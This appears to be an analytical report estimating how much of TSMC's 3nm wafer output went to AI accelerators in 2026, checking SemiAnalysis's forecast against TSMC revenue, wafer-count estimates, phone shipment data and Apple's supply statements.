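Accelerator designers wanted more transistors on each chip but had run into the same physical limit, because a die can't be larger than the reticle limit. Nvidia's 5nm-family process can fit at most a little over 100 billion transistors on one die, according to PC Gamer. To go beyond that, a company can join more dies together, which makes packaging harder, or move to a denser process.

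Nvidia's Rubin has 60% more transistors than Blackwell but the same number of large compute dies. TSMC's 3nm process (N3) alone doesn't account for the increase, since Patel and Ahmad expected most designs to gain only about 30% in density. Nvidia also moved input and output circuits onto chiplets, which left more room on the main dies for computing.

Power was the other reason for making Rubin on 3nm. Chu and colleagues report that a Rubin GPU can draw 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 watts for Blackwell, and does low-precision computing about 3.5 times as fast as the first Blackwell systems. Reaching that speed on a less efficient process would have taken even more electricity and cooling.

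N3 was the obvious choice for a large accelerator due in 2025 or 2026. Chiam and colleagues consider TSMC clearly ahead of Intel and Samsung, its only rivals at this level. TSMC had several years of practice making phone and PC chips on N3, while N2 was still too new to suit very large dies. AMD could put its MI400 compute dies on N2 sooner partly because it divides its accelerators into more pieces, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

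### Why an accelerator uses so much of a wafer

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

For an 800 mm² Rubin compute die, the formula gives about 65 dies on a 300 mm wafer (88.4 − 23.6). Each GPU needs two, so a wafer could supply 32 GPUs if every die worked. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a basic Mac processor is 160 mm², which gives about 390 dies per wafer. One Rubin GPU takes as much of a wafer as about 12 of these Mac processors, or an even larger number of phone processors, which are generally smaller.

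Defects widen the gap. With the simple yield model and defect density used earlier, about 79% of 160 mm² dies would work but only 30% of 800 mm² dies, so a wafer would supply about 307 Mac processors or 10 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia can get more usable chips by switching off faulty parts, as it does with Vera, which uses 88 of the 91 cores on its die.

SemiAnalysis's own conversion gives about 6.4 Rubins per wafer, fewer than either calculation. The same scenario implies 13.7 TPU v7s per wafer. This difference affects the forecast because Nvidia would need more than twice as many wafers as Google to sell the same number of accelerators.

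The supporting chips explain only part of the low Rubin figure. A rack has half a Vera CPU and half an NVLink switch for each GPU. If both have dies as large as Rubin's, each GPU needs the equivalent of three large dies. At 65 dies per wafer, getting 6.4 GPUs from a wafer would mean only about 30% of the dies worked, which is the yield the simple model predicts if Nvidia can't use any faulty dies. SemiAnalysis either assumed low yields or also counted wafers for the chiplets, the switches between racks and the optical processors.

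### From a product to a number of wafers

A product record shows which process a chip needs, but not how many chips the company orders. Published counts of the same product can be hard to reconcile. Nomura estimated the year's supply at 1.63 million Rubin chips, enough to fill about 22,600 racks. At Buck's rate of 1,000 racks a month, shipping them would take nearly two years. But Buck said "more than" 1,000, and was describing shipments near the start of Rubin's sales. Some chips also go into smaller servers, and others were probably waiting for parts.

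Even an exact chip count would leave a wide range of wafer estimates. At SemiAnalysis's 6.4 GPUs per wafer, 1.63 million Rubins need about 255,000 N3 wafers. Counting only the compute dies and assuming 70% of them work gives about 72,000. Nvidia and TSMC don't disclose the yields that would narrow this range.

Google's and Amazon's chip shipments are harder to track than Nvidia's because the two companies design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, so most of the chips are never recorded as sales. Analysts can use Nvidia's $20 billion as a starting point for estimating how many Rubin systems it shipped, but there is no comparable figure for Trainium3 or TPU v7.

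## TSMC's accounts and outside wafer counts

N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 23% in the third quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later. Over the same period, HPC, the category that contains AI chips, rose from 57% of total revenue to 68%. Both increases fit SemiAnalysis's forecast but can't prove it, because TSMC doesn't publish N3 sales by product category.

The table's 2025 figures come from TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) and *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 come from TSMC's April call and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives the text of the October call in Chinese, and *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports the same revenue and node shares.

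Each dollar amount is a share multiplied by total revenue. The N3 amounts are upper limits because total revenue includes packaging and other services, which TSMC leaves out when it calculates node shares.

| Quarter | Total revenue | N2 | N3 | N5 | HPC | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | Not listed | 23% ($7.6 billion) | 37% | 57% ($18.9 billion) | 30% ($9.9 billion) |
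| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | Not listed | 28% ($9.4 billion) | 35% | 55% ($18.6 billion) | 32% ($10.8 billion) |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | Not listed | 25% ($9.0 billion) | 36% | 61% ($21.9 billion) | 26% ($9.3 billion) |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 3% | 30% ($12.1 billion) | 33% | 66% ($26.5 billion) | 22% ($8.8 billion) |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 8% | 33% ($15.4 billion) | 28% | 68% ($31.8 billion) | 21% ($9.8 billion) |

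### N3 sales and phone sales

Until early 2026, N3 revenue moved with phone revenue. N3 revenue rose by about 24% in the last quarter of 2025, when phone revenue grew and HPC revenue slipped. In the next quarter, phone revenue dropped and N3 revenue fell by about 5%, even though HPC revenue grew by nearly a fifth. Most of the added HPC revenue must have come from other nodes or from packaging. TSMC was still making Nvidia's Blackwell on N5 at the time.

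That pattern ended in the second quarter of 2026, when N3 sales rose by about a third while phone revenue fell again. N3 sales rose another 28% in the third quarter. The timing fits Nvidia's move to N3. Vera Rubin was ramping into full production by July, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an accelerator's logic wafers are finished about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, so TSMC was probably shipping Rubin wafers in quantity by the second quarter. This is the best evidence in the accounts that AI companies were taking a larger share of N3.

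The smartphone share fell from 30% to 21% because TSMC's other sales grew, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Phone revenue was almost unchanged, at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion a year later. It rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, a smaller seasonal increase than the 19% of a year earlier. 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results* attributes the 19% increase mainly to the iPhone 17.

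Phone companies had also moved some of their spending to N2, which brought in about $3.7 billion in the third quarter. If they accounted for half of that, their spending on all the older nodes fell by about a fifth in a year, to $7.9 billion. TSMC doesn't publish their actual share of N2 revenue.

### How far the accounts narrow AI's share

In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC's phone revenue exceeded its N3 revenue, so phone chips could in principle have filled every N3 wafer. A year later, even after an allowance for packaging, at least a quarter of N3 sales must have come from other products. HPC revenue was at least twice N3 revenue. The accounts alone are therefore compatible with almost any AI share of N3.

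A more useful check is to calculate what other customers would have spent if SemiAnalysis was right. If AI took 60% of N3 revenue in the third quarter of 2026, all other customers together would have spent about $6.2 billion. TSMC's entire N3 revenue a year earlier was $7.6 billion, which included some wafers that Google and AMD bought for accelerators. The other customers' spending would therefore have had to fall by less than a fifth, which is easy to believe because some phone chips were moving to N2.

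An 86% share of the same revenue would leave $2.2 billion for everyone else. Phone and PC companies would have to move most of their N3 business elsewhere, and in the autumn of 2026 TSMC still had too little N2 capacity to absorb much of it. SemiAnalysis expected the 86% share in 2027, when TSMC planned to have far more N2 capacity.

HPC revenue is also a poor measure of AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging for their accelerators in all of 2025. TSMC's HPC revenue was $37.4 billion in the second half of that year alone. Epoch's estimate leaves out networking chips, host CPUs and smaller AI companies, but these omissions would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

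On TSMC's July call, Wei said that AI agents were reviving demand for CPUs in AI data centers, which means more chips are hard to classify as AI or non-AI. In April, he listed HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of memory stacks, among the products made on N3. SemiAnalysis's AI-related category doesn't include them, although nearly all HBM goes into AI accelerators.

Wei has come close to confirming the direction of the forecast. When an analyst asked in April which applications were driving demand for N3, he answered that it was "still the HPC AI applications". He was explaining why TSMC would add N3 capacity, and he did not give those applications' share.

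On the same call he said of the shortage that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". SemiAnalysis assumes that TSMC gives AI companies priority, so this statement counts against the forecast if it is accurate. But a supplier would probably say this even if it did favor some customers, since Apple and Qualcomm were listening. By July Wei was describing a more active role, in which TSMC worked with customers to allocate wafers and balance supplies of CPUs, GPUs and XPUs (custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs). He was talking about data-center chips, and didn't say how TSMC would choose between those and phone chips.

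### From revenue to wafers

SemiAnalysis forecast a share of wafers, but a node's revenue can rise without any increase in wafers. Across all nodes, TSMC shipped 3% fewer wafers in the last quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter but reported 1.9% more revenue (TSMC, 2026). In *Chip manufacturing*, heise online interpreted the year-end results as a sign that chip prices were rising. A shift toward newer nodes also raises average revenue per wafer.

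Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer shipments by dividing each node's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. For N3 it assumes a central price of $20,000, with a likely range of $17,000 to $22,000. By this method, TSMC shipped about 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. They made up about 10% of all the wafers TSMC shipped and 28% of its wafer revenue.

Epoch compares its results with SemiAnalysis's counts for 2025, which are not in the text of SemiAnalysis's N3 article. The last column below shows the average price at which the two would agree.

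| Quarter | Epoch AI's estimate | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Price that reconciles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Q2 2025 | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Q3 2025 | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Q4 2025 | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch's counts are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, and Epoch suspects this is because it uses a fixed price. Real prices vary with the version of N3, the customer and the contract. The agreement makes the total more credible, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because SemiAnalysis says it checks its models against companies' reported results.

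The same method gives a first estimate for the second quarter of 2026. N3's 30% share of $40.2 billion is $12.06 billion, which at $20,000 per wafer equals 603,000 wafers, or 201,000 a month. TechNode put N3 capacity that quarter at only 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. The revenue-based estimate would fall within that range only if the average wafer cost about $23,000 to $25,100, which is above the top of Epoch's price range.

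Most of the gap comes from applying N3's share of wafer revenue to TSMC's total revenue. Epoch's N3 revenue figures for the last two quarters of 2025 are 87% and 85% of what this calculation gives. If the ratio was 86% in the second quarter of 2026, N3 wafers brought in about $10.4 billion.

| Assumed price per wafer | Wafers a month, from total revenue | Wafers a month, from wafer revenue only |
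|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | 236,000 | 203,000 |
| $20,000 | 201,000 | 173,000 |
| $22,000 | 183,000 | 157,000 |
| $25,000 | 161,000 | 138,000 |

With the correction, Epoch's usual price gives 173,000 wafers a month, just inside TechNode's range. Any price from about $19,800 to $21,600 would put the count within that range. TSMC's accounts and the trade report therefore support each other, although the accounts reflect shipments and the report gives capacity. Most wafers shipped in the second quarter had entered the fabs in the first, when capacity may have been smaller.

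The third quarter is harder to match. On the same assumptions, N3 revenue implies 221,000 wafers a month, 28% more than in the second quarter. TSMC was converting N5 tools to N3, but a fab's output doesn't normally grow that much in three months.

Higher prices probably explain part of the increase. TechNode reported that prices were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year, and at $23,000 a wafer the estimate falls to about 192,000 wafers a month. TSMC also drew on wafers it had already started. Its inventory grew in the first quarter, partly because of demand for N3, and shrank by five days' worth in the third as shipments increased. Treating the rise in N3 revenue as a rise in factory output would therefore overestimate how quickly TSMC expanded.

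N3's profitability is also consistent with higher prices. In April TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average in the second half of 2026. Lower production costs could have the same effect, and Huang didn't distinguish between the two.

### Do SemiAnalysis's own numbers add up?

SemiAnalysis's forecast leaves roughly 40% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 for chips other than AI. Its 437,000 phone wafers have to come from that share, so total output must be at least 437,000 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.1 million wafers.

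TSMC easily passed that minimum. SemiAnalysis's quarterly counts for 2025 already add up to 1.185 million wafers. In 2026, N3 revenue for the first three quarters implies about 1.25 million, even at $25,000 a wafer and with packaging excluded. The 437,000 figure therefore doesn't contradict the 60% forecast, but it is little evidence for the forecast because the minimum was so easy to pass.

The non-AI 40% also has to include PC processors, ordinary server CPUs and car chips. The table shows how many wafers would be left for them at different output levels if AI took exactly 60%.

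| Total N3 output in 2026 | Where the total comes from | Non-AI wafers | Left after phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 million | Minimum implied by the forecast | 437,000 | None |
| 1.19 million | SemiAnalysis's total for 2025 | 474,000 | 37,000 |
| 1.54 million | Its Q4 2025 count, repeated for four quarters | 616,000 | 179,000 |
| 1.92 million | 160,000 a month all year | 768,000 | 331,000 |
| 2.10 million | 175,000 a month all year | 840,000 | 403,000 |

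The first two rows leave too little for Apple's Macs and Intel's PC chips. The third is reasonable, since 179,000 wafers would make about 55 million chips the size of a basic Mac processor at the yield assumed earlier. The last two rows would allow over 100 million such chips. SemiAnalysis probably had in mind a figure near the middle of the table, though it may have expected large orders for server CPUs that it classed as non-AI.

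The wafers on the AI side are harder to account for. If TSMC made 1.54 million N3 wafers, AI-related chips would have used about 920,000 of them. Nomura's estimate of Rubin supply accounts for only about 255,000, even at SemiAnalysis's low number of GPUs per wafer. Other AI chips would have to use the remaining wafers, about 665,000.

Google is the obvious candidate for the remaining wafers, but its volumes were small at the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Google received 310,000 TPU v7s in the first quarter, which would have needed about 23,000 wafers at the 13.7 chips per wafer implied by SemiAnalysis's scenarios. Google, Amazon and AMD would all have had to increase their orders very quickly to make up the difference.

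Timing explains some of the shortfall. Nomura counted chips available in 2026, but wafers that TSMC finished late in the year go into chips that ship in 2027, when far more Rubins were due. Separately sold Vera CPUs, Amazon's Gravitons and network switches also add to the total. But AI's share was probably well below 60% in the first quarter, before Rubin wafers arrived in quantity, so it had to be well above 60% later for the year to average 60%. The sudden rise in N3 revenue from the second quarter makes that possible. On these numbers, 60% looks high for the full year and more plausible for the second half.

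Adding up demand for every product also tends to overestimate the total. TSMC collects demand figures directly from its customers, and Wei said in July that he believed each of them, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Every chief executive plans aggressively, and they can't all win the same business. TSMC therefore estimates total demand itself and checks whether the data centers are actually being built.

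### Why Epoch found only 12% in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025. SemiAnalysis's forecast of nearly 60% for 2026 covers only TSMC's 3nm capacity, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

| | Epoch AI's 12% | SemiAnalysis's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Chips produced in 2025 | Wafer output in 2026 |
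| Chips counted | Accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Accelerators, host CPUs and networking chips |
| Total they are divided by | All 3nm to 5nm wafers worldwide | TSMC's N3 wafers |

Twelve percent of Epoch's total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers is roughly 400,000. TSMC made most of these on N5. If it had made all 400,000 on N3, they would have taken about a third of N3 output in 2025, by SemiAnalysis's count of that output. Moving accelerators from one node to the next can therefore nearly triple the percentage even if the number of AI wafers stays the same.

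The move to N3 doesn't fully explain the forecast. A 60% share of 1.54 million N3 wafers in 2026 is about 924,000, more than twice Epoch's figure of 400,000, and Nvidia was still using N5 for Blackwell. The remainder has to come from SemiAnalysis's wider category, lower assumed yields and growth in the number of AI chips. TSMC's HPC revenue grew by 68% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, so strong growth is realistic, but the forecast requires a lot of it in one year.

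Epoch's longer methodology gives about 10% instead of 12%, mostly because its total wafer count is higher. Both estimates imply close to 400,000 wafers for accelerators. The 12% estimate compares these with all wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025, when output was lower. The longer methodology uses a shorter manufacturing delay, so its total includes more of late 2025.

The same four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM supply by value, according to Epoch's shorter account, or about 87% and 90% according to its longer one. Those shares were already high in 2025 because few other products need CoWoS or HBM, whereas accelerators shared advanced logic lines with phones and PCs. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory, rather than logic wafers, were the main limits on AI chip production that year. It also thought that Apple alone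 probably used more N3 wafers that year than all four AI designers combined.

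## Phone market data: did weak demand free wafers?

SemiAnalysis expected phones to be the largest users of N3 after AI in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues suggested that phones could act as a "release valve" for the shortage. They argued that more expensive memory would make phones cost more to build, so phone companies would raise their prices and people would buy fewer phones. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek would then order fewer processors, and TSMC would give their N3 wafers to AI companies.

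In March 2026, the idea that weak phone demand would free wafers was only a scenario. Chiam and colleagues wrote that phone-chip customers were still ordering as if phone sales would grow by a few percent that year, but that there were early signs the industry would cut its forecasts to a low double-digit decline. The Decoder reported the scenario in the present tense, as if it were already happening.

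The first three steps happened in 2026, and phone sales fell at least as much as SemiAnalysis expected. But most of the lost sales were of cheap phones, which don't use N3. There is no documented case of TSMC moving N3 wafers from a phone company to an AI company.

### The 5% and 25% scenarios

Chiam and colleagues estimated what TSMC could make if it reassigned 5% or 25% of the 437,000 N3 wafers they expected phone chips to use in 2026. The GPU and TPU columns below are alternatives, since TSMC can use each wafer only once.

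| Phone wafers reassigned | Number of wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | About 0.1 million | 4.6 | About 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | About 0.7 million | 6.4 | About 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The two Rubin rates differ only because of rounding. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, 21,850 wafers make 140,000 GPUs, which rounds to 0.1 million.

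These are small amounts for TSMC. The 25% scenario equals about three weeks of N3 output, and the 5% scenario about four days, at the 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month that TechNode reported for the second quarter. If TSMC makes 1.54 million N3 wafers in 2026, reassigning a quarter of the phone wafers to AI would raise AI's share from just under 60% to about 67%. Phone and PC companies would have to give up far more than that for AI to reach 86% in 2027.

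Even 6.4 Rubins per wafer is only a fifth of the 32 that a wafer with no defects would supply. Defects and the other chips needed for each GPU may explain the gap. If a TPU v7 also needs two dies of that size, and SemiAnalysis counted no other chips with it, then 13.7 TPUs per wafer require 27.4 working dies, a yield of 42%. At the same yield, 6.4 Rubins per wafer would mean that each uses as much silicon as 4.3 large dies. The GPU itself accounts for two of those, and its half share of a Vera CPU and of an NVLink switch adds roughly one more, counting only Vera's main die. The remaining 1.3 could be Vera's smaller dies, the switches between racks and the optical signal processors.

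That would explain why Google gets twice as many accelerators from a wafer as Nvidia does, but 42% is still a low yield for designs that can work with some faulty circuits. SemiAnalysis may have assumed that an accelerator wafer takes more machine time than a phone wafer, so that canceling 100 phone wafers makes room for fewer than 100 accelerator wafers. It may also have left out chips that TSMC would finish too late to count toward 2026. The article doesn't mention either assumption.

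If 70% of the dies worked and only the GPU dies were counted, 109,250 wafers would make about 2.5 million Rubins instead of SemiAnalysis's 0.7 million. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many complete systems Nvidia could build, since the extra GPUs would also need CPUs and switches.

### Memory costs and phone prices

In April 2026, TrendForce's *MediaTek, Qualcomm Reportedly Cut 4nm Wafer Starts* (2026) relayed a Commercial Times report that phone-chip companies were being quoted memory prices four times as high as a year earlier. A phone with 12 GB of working memory and 256 GB of storage cost about NT$3,000 (roughly $95) more to build. By the third quarter, memory costs were about 350% higher than a year earlier, according to the market research firm IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). They were still rising, but by a low double-digit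 percentage per quarter instead of the earlier 50% to 100%.

AI companies helped cause this, because memory makers were using more of their capacity for HBM and had less left for phones. The AI boom was therefore hurting phone companies through memory prices, whether or not it also took their N3 wafers.

Cheap phones suffered most because memory makes up more of their cost. Wccftech's *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines* puts the contract price of phone DRAM at around $10 per gigabyte. At that price, a basic phone with 4 GB needs $40 of DRAM, plus storage, which makes it very hard to sell for under $100. A flagship with 12 GB needs $120 of DRAM but may sell for $1,000 or more. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) says memory made up more than 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones by August.

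Companies passed much of the increase on to buyers. IDC expected the average phone to sell for $581 in 2026, 27.6% more than in 2025. That exaggerates how much a typical model's price rose, because the average also goes up when fewer cheap phones are sold. Companies shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, and shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. If they fell by 60% over the whole year, and the lost sales would have averaged about $80 each, the average price would rise by about 7% even if no phone became more expensive. Most of the 27.6% must come from higher prices or from buyers choosing better phones.

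### How far phone sales fell

Phone shipments started to fall in the first quarter of 2026, after ten quarters of growth, according to IDC's *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026). The decline became severe in the third quarter. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* reports that Omdia, another research firm, found much the same thing.

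| Quarter of 2026 | Phones shipped, by IDC's count | Change from a year earlier, IDC | Change from a year earlier, Omdia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 289.7 million | −4.1% | +1% |
| Second | 276.3 million | −7.4% | −4% |
| Third | 255.3 million | −22.0% | −20% |

The two firms disagreed more about the full year. Omdia expected a 12% decline. In August, IDC had forecast a 16.7% decline. Given IDC's figures for the first three quarters, shipments would have to fall by about 30% in the fourth to match that forecast. Omdia's forecast matches the low double-digit decline that Chiam and colleagues described in March, while IDC's is somewhat worse.

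Shipments of phones' main processors, called systems-on-chip (SoCs), fell too. They dropped 15% year over year in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone SoC Shipments Fall 15% YoY in H1 2026* (2026), which attributes the decline to memory costs, phone makers' caution about inventory, and people keeping their phones longer. Counterpoint reported a 21% fall for the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Smartphone Chip Shipments Drop 21% as Apple Gains While Rivals Slide* (2026). The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES counted 270 million processors in that quarter, 25.8% fewer than a year earlier, in *產銷調查：手機市況持續疲弱 4Q26全球手機AP出貨量預估年減22.2%* (2026).

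Processor orders don't follow phone sales exactly. DIGITIMES found that processor shipments rose 4.9% between the second and third quarters because phone makers were stocking up for the holidays. IDC reported that some companies had raised production plans despite poor sales because they expected parts to become even scarcer in 2027. Such a company may keep its wafer orders and end up with unsold phones.

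### Why cheap phones free few 3nm wafers

If N3 phone wafers fell by the 16.7% that IDC forecasts for the whole phone market, the drop would free about 73,000 wafers. But few of the missing phones would have had N3 processors. *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (Gibson, 2026) gives IDC's third-quarter figures by company, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Company | Change from a year earlier | Phones lost | Share of the total fall |
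|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −4.0% | 2.4 million | 3% |
| Samsung | −5.8% | 3.6 million | 5% |
| Xiaomi | −29.2% | 12.7 million | 18% |
| OPPO | −34.5% | 13.5 million | 19% |
| vivo | −31.5% | 8.8 million | 12% |
| Others | −32.5% | 31.2 million | 43% |

Apple matters most for N3, and it lost very few sales. For the full year, IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by 1.3% and Android shipments by 24.3%. Counterpoint's market shares imply a similar split among processors in the third quarter, with Apple's shipments roughly flat, MediaTek's down about 35% and Qualcomm's down about 30%.

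The iPhone 17 increased demand for N3. Sohail's *iPhone 17 Success Has Increased TSMC 3nm Chipset Orders* reported that TSMC was receiving more orders because of the phone, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone AP-SoC Market Share* forecasts that shipments of the phone's A19 processors will exceed those of the previous generation. According to Omdia, Apple then delayed the basic iPhone 18 until 2027, which kept the iPhone 17 on sale longer. Apple therefore still needed N3 processors for its main model after it launched the iPhone 18 Pro in September.

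N3 also goes into only a minority of phones. If a phone processor measures 100 mm², about 640 fit on a wafer, and about 550 of them work at the defect density assumed earlier. SemiAnalysis's 437,000 wafers would then supply about 240 million phones, less than a quarter of the year's total. Sohail cites an estimate that a third of 2026 phone processors would use TSMC's 3nm or 2nm processes. That is consistent with the lower figure here because it includes 2nm.

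Most of the canceled phones had older processors. Wccftech describes 4nm chips as common in cheap and mid-range models. According to Counterpoint Research, some companies were switching their cheapest phones to 4G chips from the Chinese supplier UNISOC to save money. Canceling these phones may free wafers on older processes, but TSMC can't immediately use those lines to make Rubin chips.

Sales of expensive Android phones weakened somewhat. Qualcomm lost premium sales because Samsung put its own Exynos 2600 processor in some Galaxy S26 phones, after using only Qualcomm chips in the previous generation. This reduced Qualcomm's need for N3 wafers, but memory prices weren't the reason. Xiaomi's flagship phones also sold poorly. Counterpoint said in July that MediaTek's newest premium chip was doing well, but later reported a second-quarter slowdown in the wider premium series.

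To estimate roughly how many wafers weak demand could free, suppose Apple uses two-thirds of the N3 phone wafers, Android flagships use the rest, and all of these companies had planned for 3% growth. If Apple's sales fell by 1.3%, it would be about 4% below its plan. If Android flagship sales fell by 10%, those companies would be about 13% below theirs. Together they would need 7% fewer wafers than planned. That would free about 30,000 wafers, enough for 195,000 Rubins at SemiAnalysis's rate.

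That is close to the 5% scenario. To reach 25%, Android flagship orders would have to fall two-thirds below plan, or nearly half below plan if Apple used only half of the phone wafers. No 2026 sales figures suggest a drop that large.

Weak demand may free more N3 wafers in 2027. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reported that phone-chip companies were moving their best processors to 2nm, partly to avoid the overbooked 3nm lines. Scarce 2nm capacity may keep them splitting their flagship chips between two nodes through 2027, according to *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026). The processors that stay on N3 would then go into somewhat cheaper phones, whose buyers are more sensitive to price. IDC doesn't expect the phone market to recover before 2028.

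### Did AI companies get the wafers?

The clearest reports of canceled phone wafers concern 4nm. In April, TrendForce relayed reports that MediaTek and Qualcomm were cutting 4nm wafer starts, and Wccftech put the combined cut at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, enough for 15 to 20 million phone chips. Chen also reported reductions in *MediaTek, Qualcomm reportedly cut smartphone AP orders with TSMC*. heise online's *Qualcomm & Mediatek* reports that MediaTek's revenue from phone processors dropped 18% in the first quarter and that Qualcomm expected a drop of the same size in the second. These revenue figures don't show which node lost the orders.

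One report describes another company taking over capacity that phone chips had left. Saleem writes in *AMD's Lisa Su Quietly Cashes In On The Smartphone Industry's Deep Freeze* that AMD benefited when Qualcomm and MediaTek gave up some of their 4nm and 5nm lines. But AMD wanted those lines for 5nm CPUs, so the report isn't evidence that N3 wafers moved from phone chips to AI chips, even if some of the CPUs ended up in AI data centers.

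Weak demand for cheap phones could still help AI companies indirectly, if TSMC converted idle 4nm equipment to 3nm. Wccftech reported that TSMC was doing this as that demand collapsed, and that the work would take 6 to 12 months. N5 uses about 14 EUV layers and N3E about 19, so the EUV machines freed by canceling 20,000 to 30,000 4nm wafers could process only about 15,000 to 22,000 N3E wafers. That is about as many as in SemiAnalysis's 5% scenario, but the conversion time would push much of the benefit into 2027.

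Weak phone sales can't be the only reason for the conversions, since TSMC was already planning to convert 5nm tools in 2024, when the phone market was growing. AMD's interest in the same lines leaves fewer of them to convert.

TSMC hasn't said that phone companies' N3 wafers went to AI chips. On the October earnings call, which 张 transcribes, Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, but he didn't link TSMC's 5nm conversions or its sharing of capacity between nodes to canceled phone orders. TSMC's phone revenue in the third quarter was almost the same as a year earlier, which fits a market where Apple held steady and cheap phones collapsed.

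TechNode reported in June that TSMC still had a backlog of 3nm orders, so TSMC would have had no trouble selling any N3 wafers that a phone company gave up. Nvidia and Google were obvious buyers, but if Qualcomm canceled some wafers, TSMC could also have sold them to Apple, which needed more A19 processors for the iPhone 17.

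## Buyers' statements and trade reports: how other chipmakers responded

Phone and PC companies moved off N3 partly because they had planned to and partly because they couldn't get enough of it. The flagship phone processors that moved to N2 in 2026 must have been in design before the shortage became obvious. But Apple wanted more N3 chips for iPhones and Macs than it could get, and it told investors so three times that year. Its statements are better evidence than the trade reports, which mostly rely on unnamed people in the supply chain.

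### Apple's shortage

The table's January row comes from Fortune (2026) and Snell's *This is Tim* (2026), and the April row from MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The July row comes from iClarified and Snell's *One last time, this is Tim* (2026), and the November row from Snell's *He admit it!* (2026) and Liu's *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease* (2026).

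| Earnings call | Quarterly revenue | Products in short supply | Apple's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $143.8 billion | iPhone | Too few 3nm chips to meet very strong demand |
| April 2026 | $111.2 billion | iPhone | Mainly the availability of advanced nodes |
| July 2026 | $109.4 billion | Mainly Mac, also iPhone and iPad | Mainly the availability of advanced nodes |
| November 2026 | $114.5 billion | Hardware in general | Supply constraints |

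AI chips can't have been the main cause of the January shortage. Apple sold those phones in the last quarter of 2025, so TSMC had started most of the wafers around the middle of that year. Epoch AI estimated that Apple alone used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four largest AI chip designers combined. Apple's iPhone revenue had just grown 23%, and the company had probably underestimated how well the iPhone 17 would sell.

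By the summer, AI was a more likely cause of Apple's constraints. Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said in July that they would increase significantly in the September quarter and affect iPhones, Macs and iPads, iClarified reports. Oreskovic (2026) called them severe in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*. TSMC would have started many of the wafers for those devices in the first half of 2026, when it was also increasing production of Nvidia's Rubin.

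Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said the constraints did not come from a problem at a supplier. That suggests TSMC delivered the wafers Apple had ordered but had few extra to sell when Apple wanted more. Cook also had good reason not to criticize the company that makes all of Apple's advanced processors.

Apple's forecast for the September quarter gives a rough idea of its wafer shortage. Apple expected revenue to grow 9% to 11%, down from 16% in the June quarter, and Parekh attributed about 2.5 points of the slowdown to exchange rates. At the midpoint of the forecast, the remaining 3.5 points equal about $3.5 billion in revenue. If worsening shortages explain all of that and the average device sells for $1,000, Apple expected to lose sales of about 3.5 million devices.

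Those devices need between 6,000 and 12,000 wafers, based on the earlier estimates of 307 Mac processors or 550 phone processors per wafer. TSMC makes that many N3 wafers in one or two days. The true shortfall was larger, because this range excludes the sales Apple was already losing in the June quarter. But it would have to be at least nine times this range's upper end to match the 109,250 wafers in SemiAnalysis's 25% scenario. Apple's statements confirm that N3 was scarce, but they are weak evidence that many N3 wafers went to AI companies.

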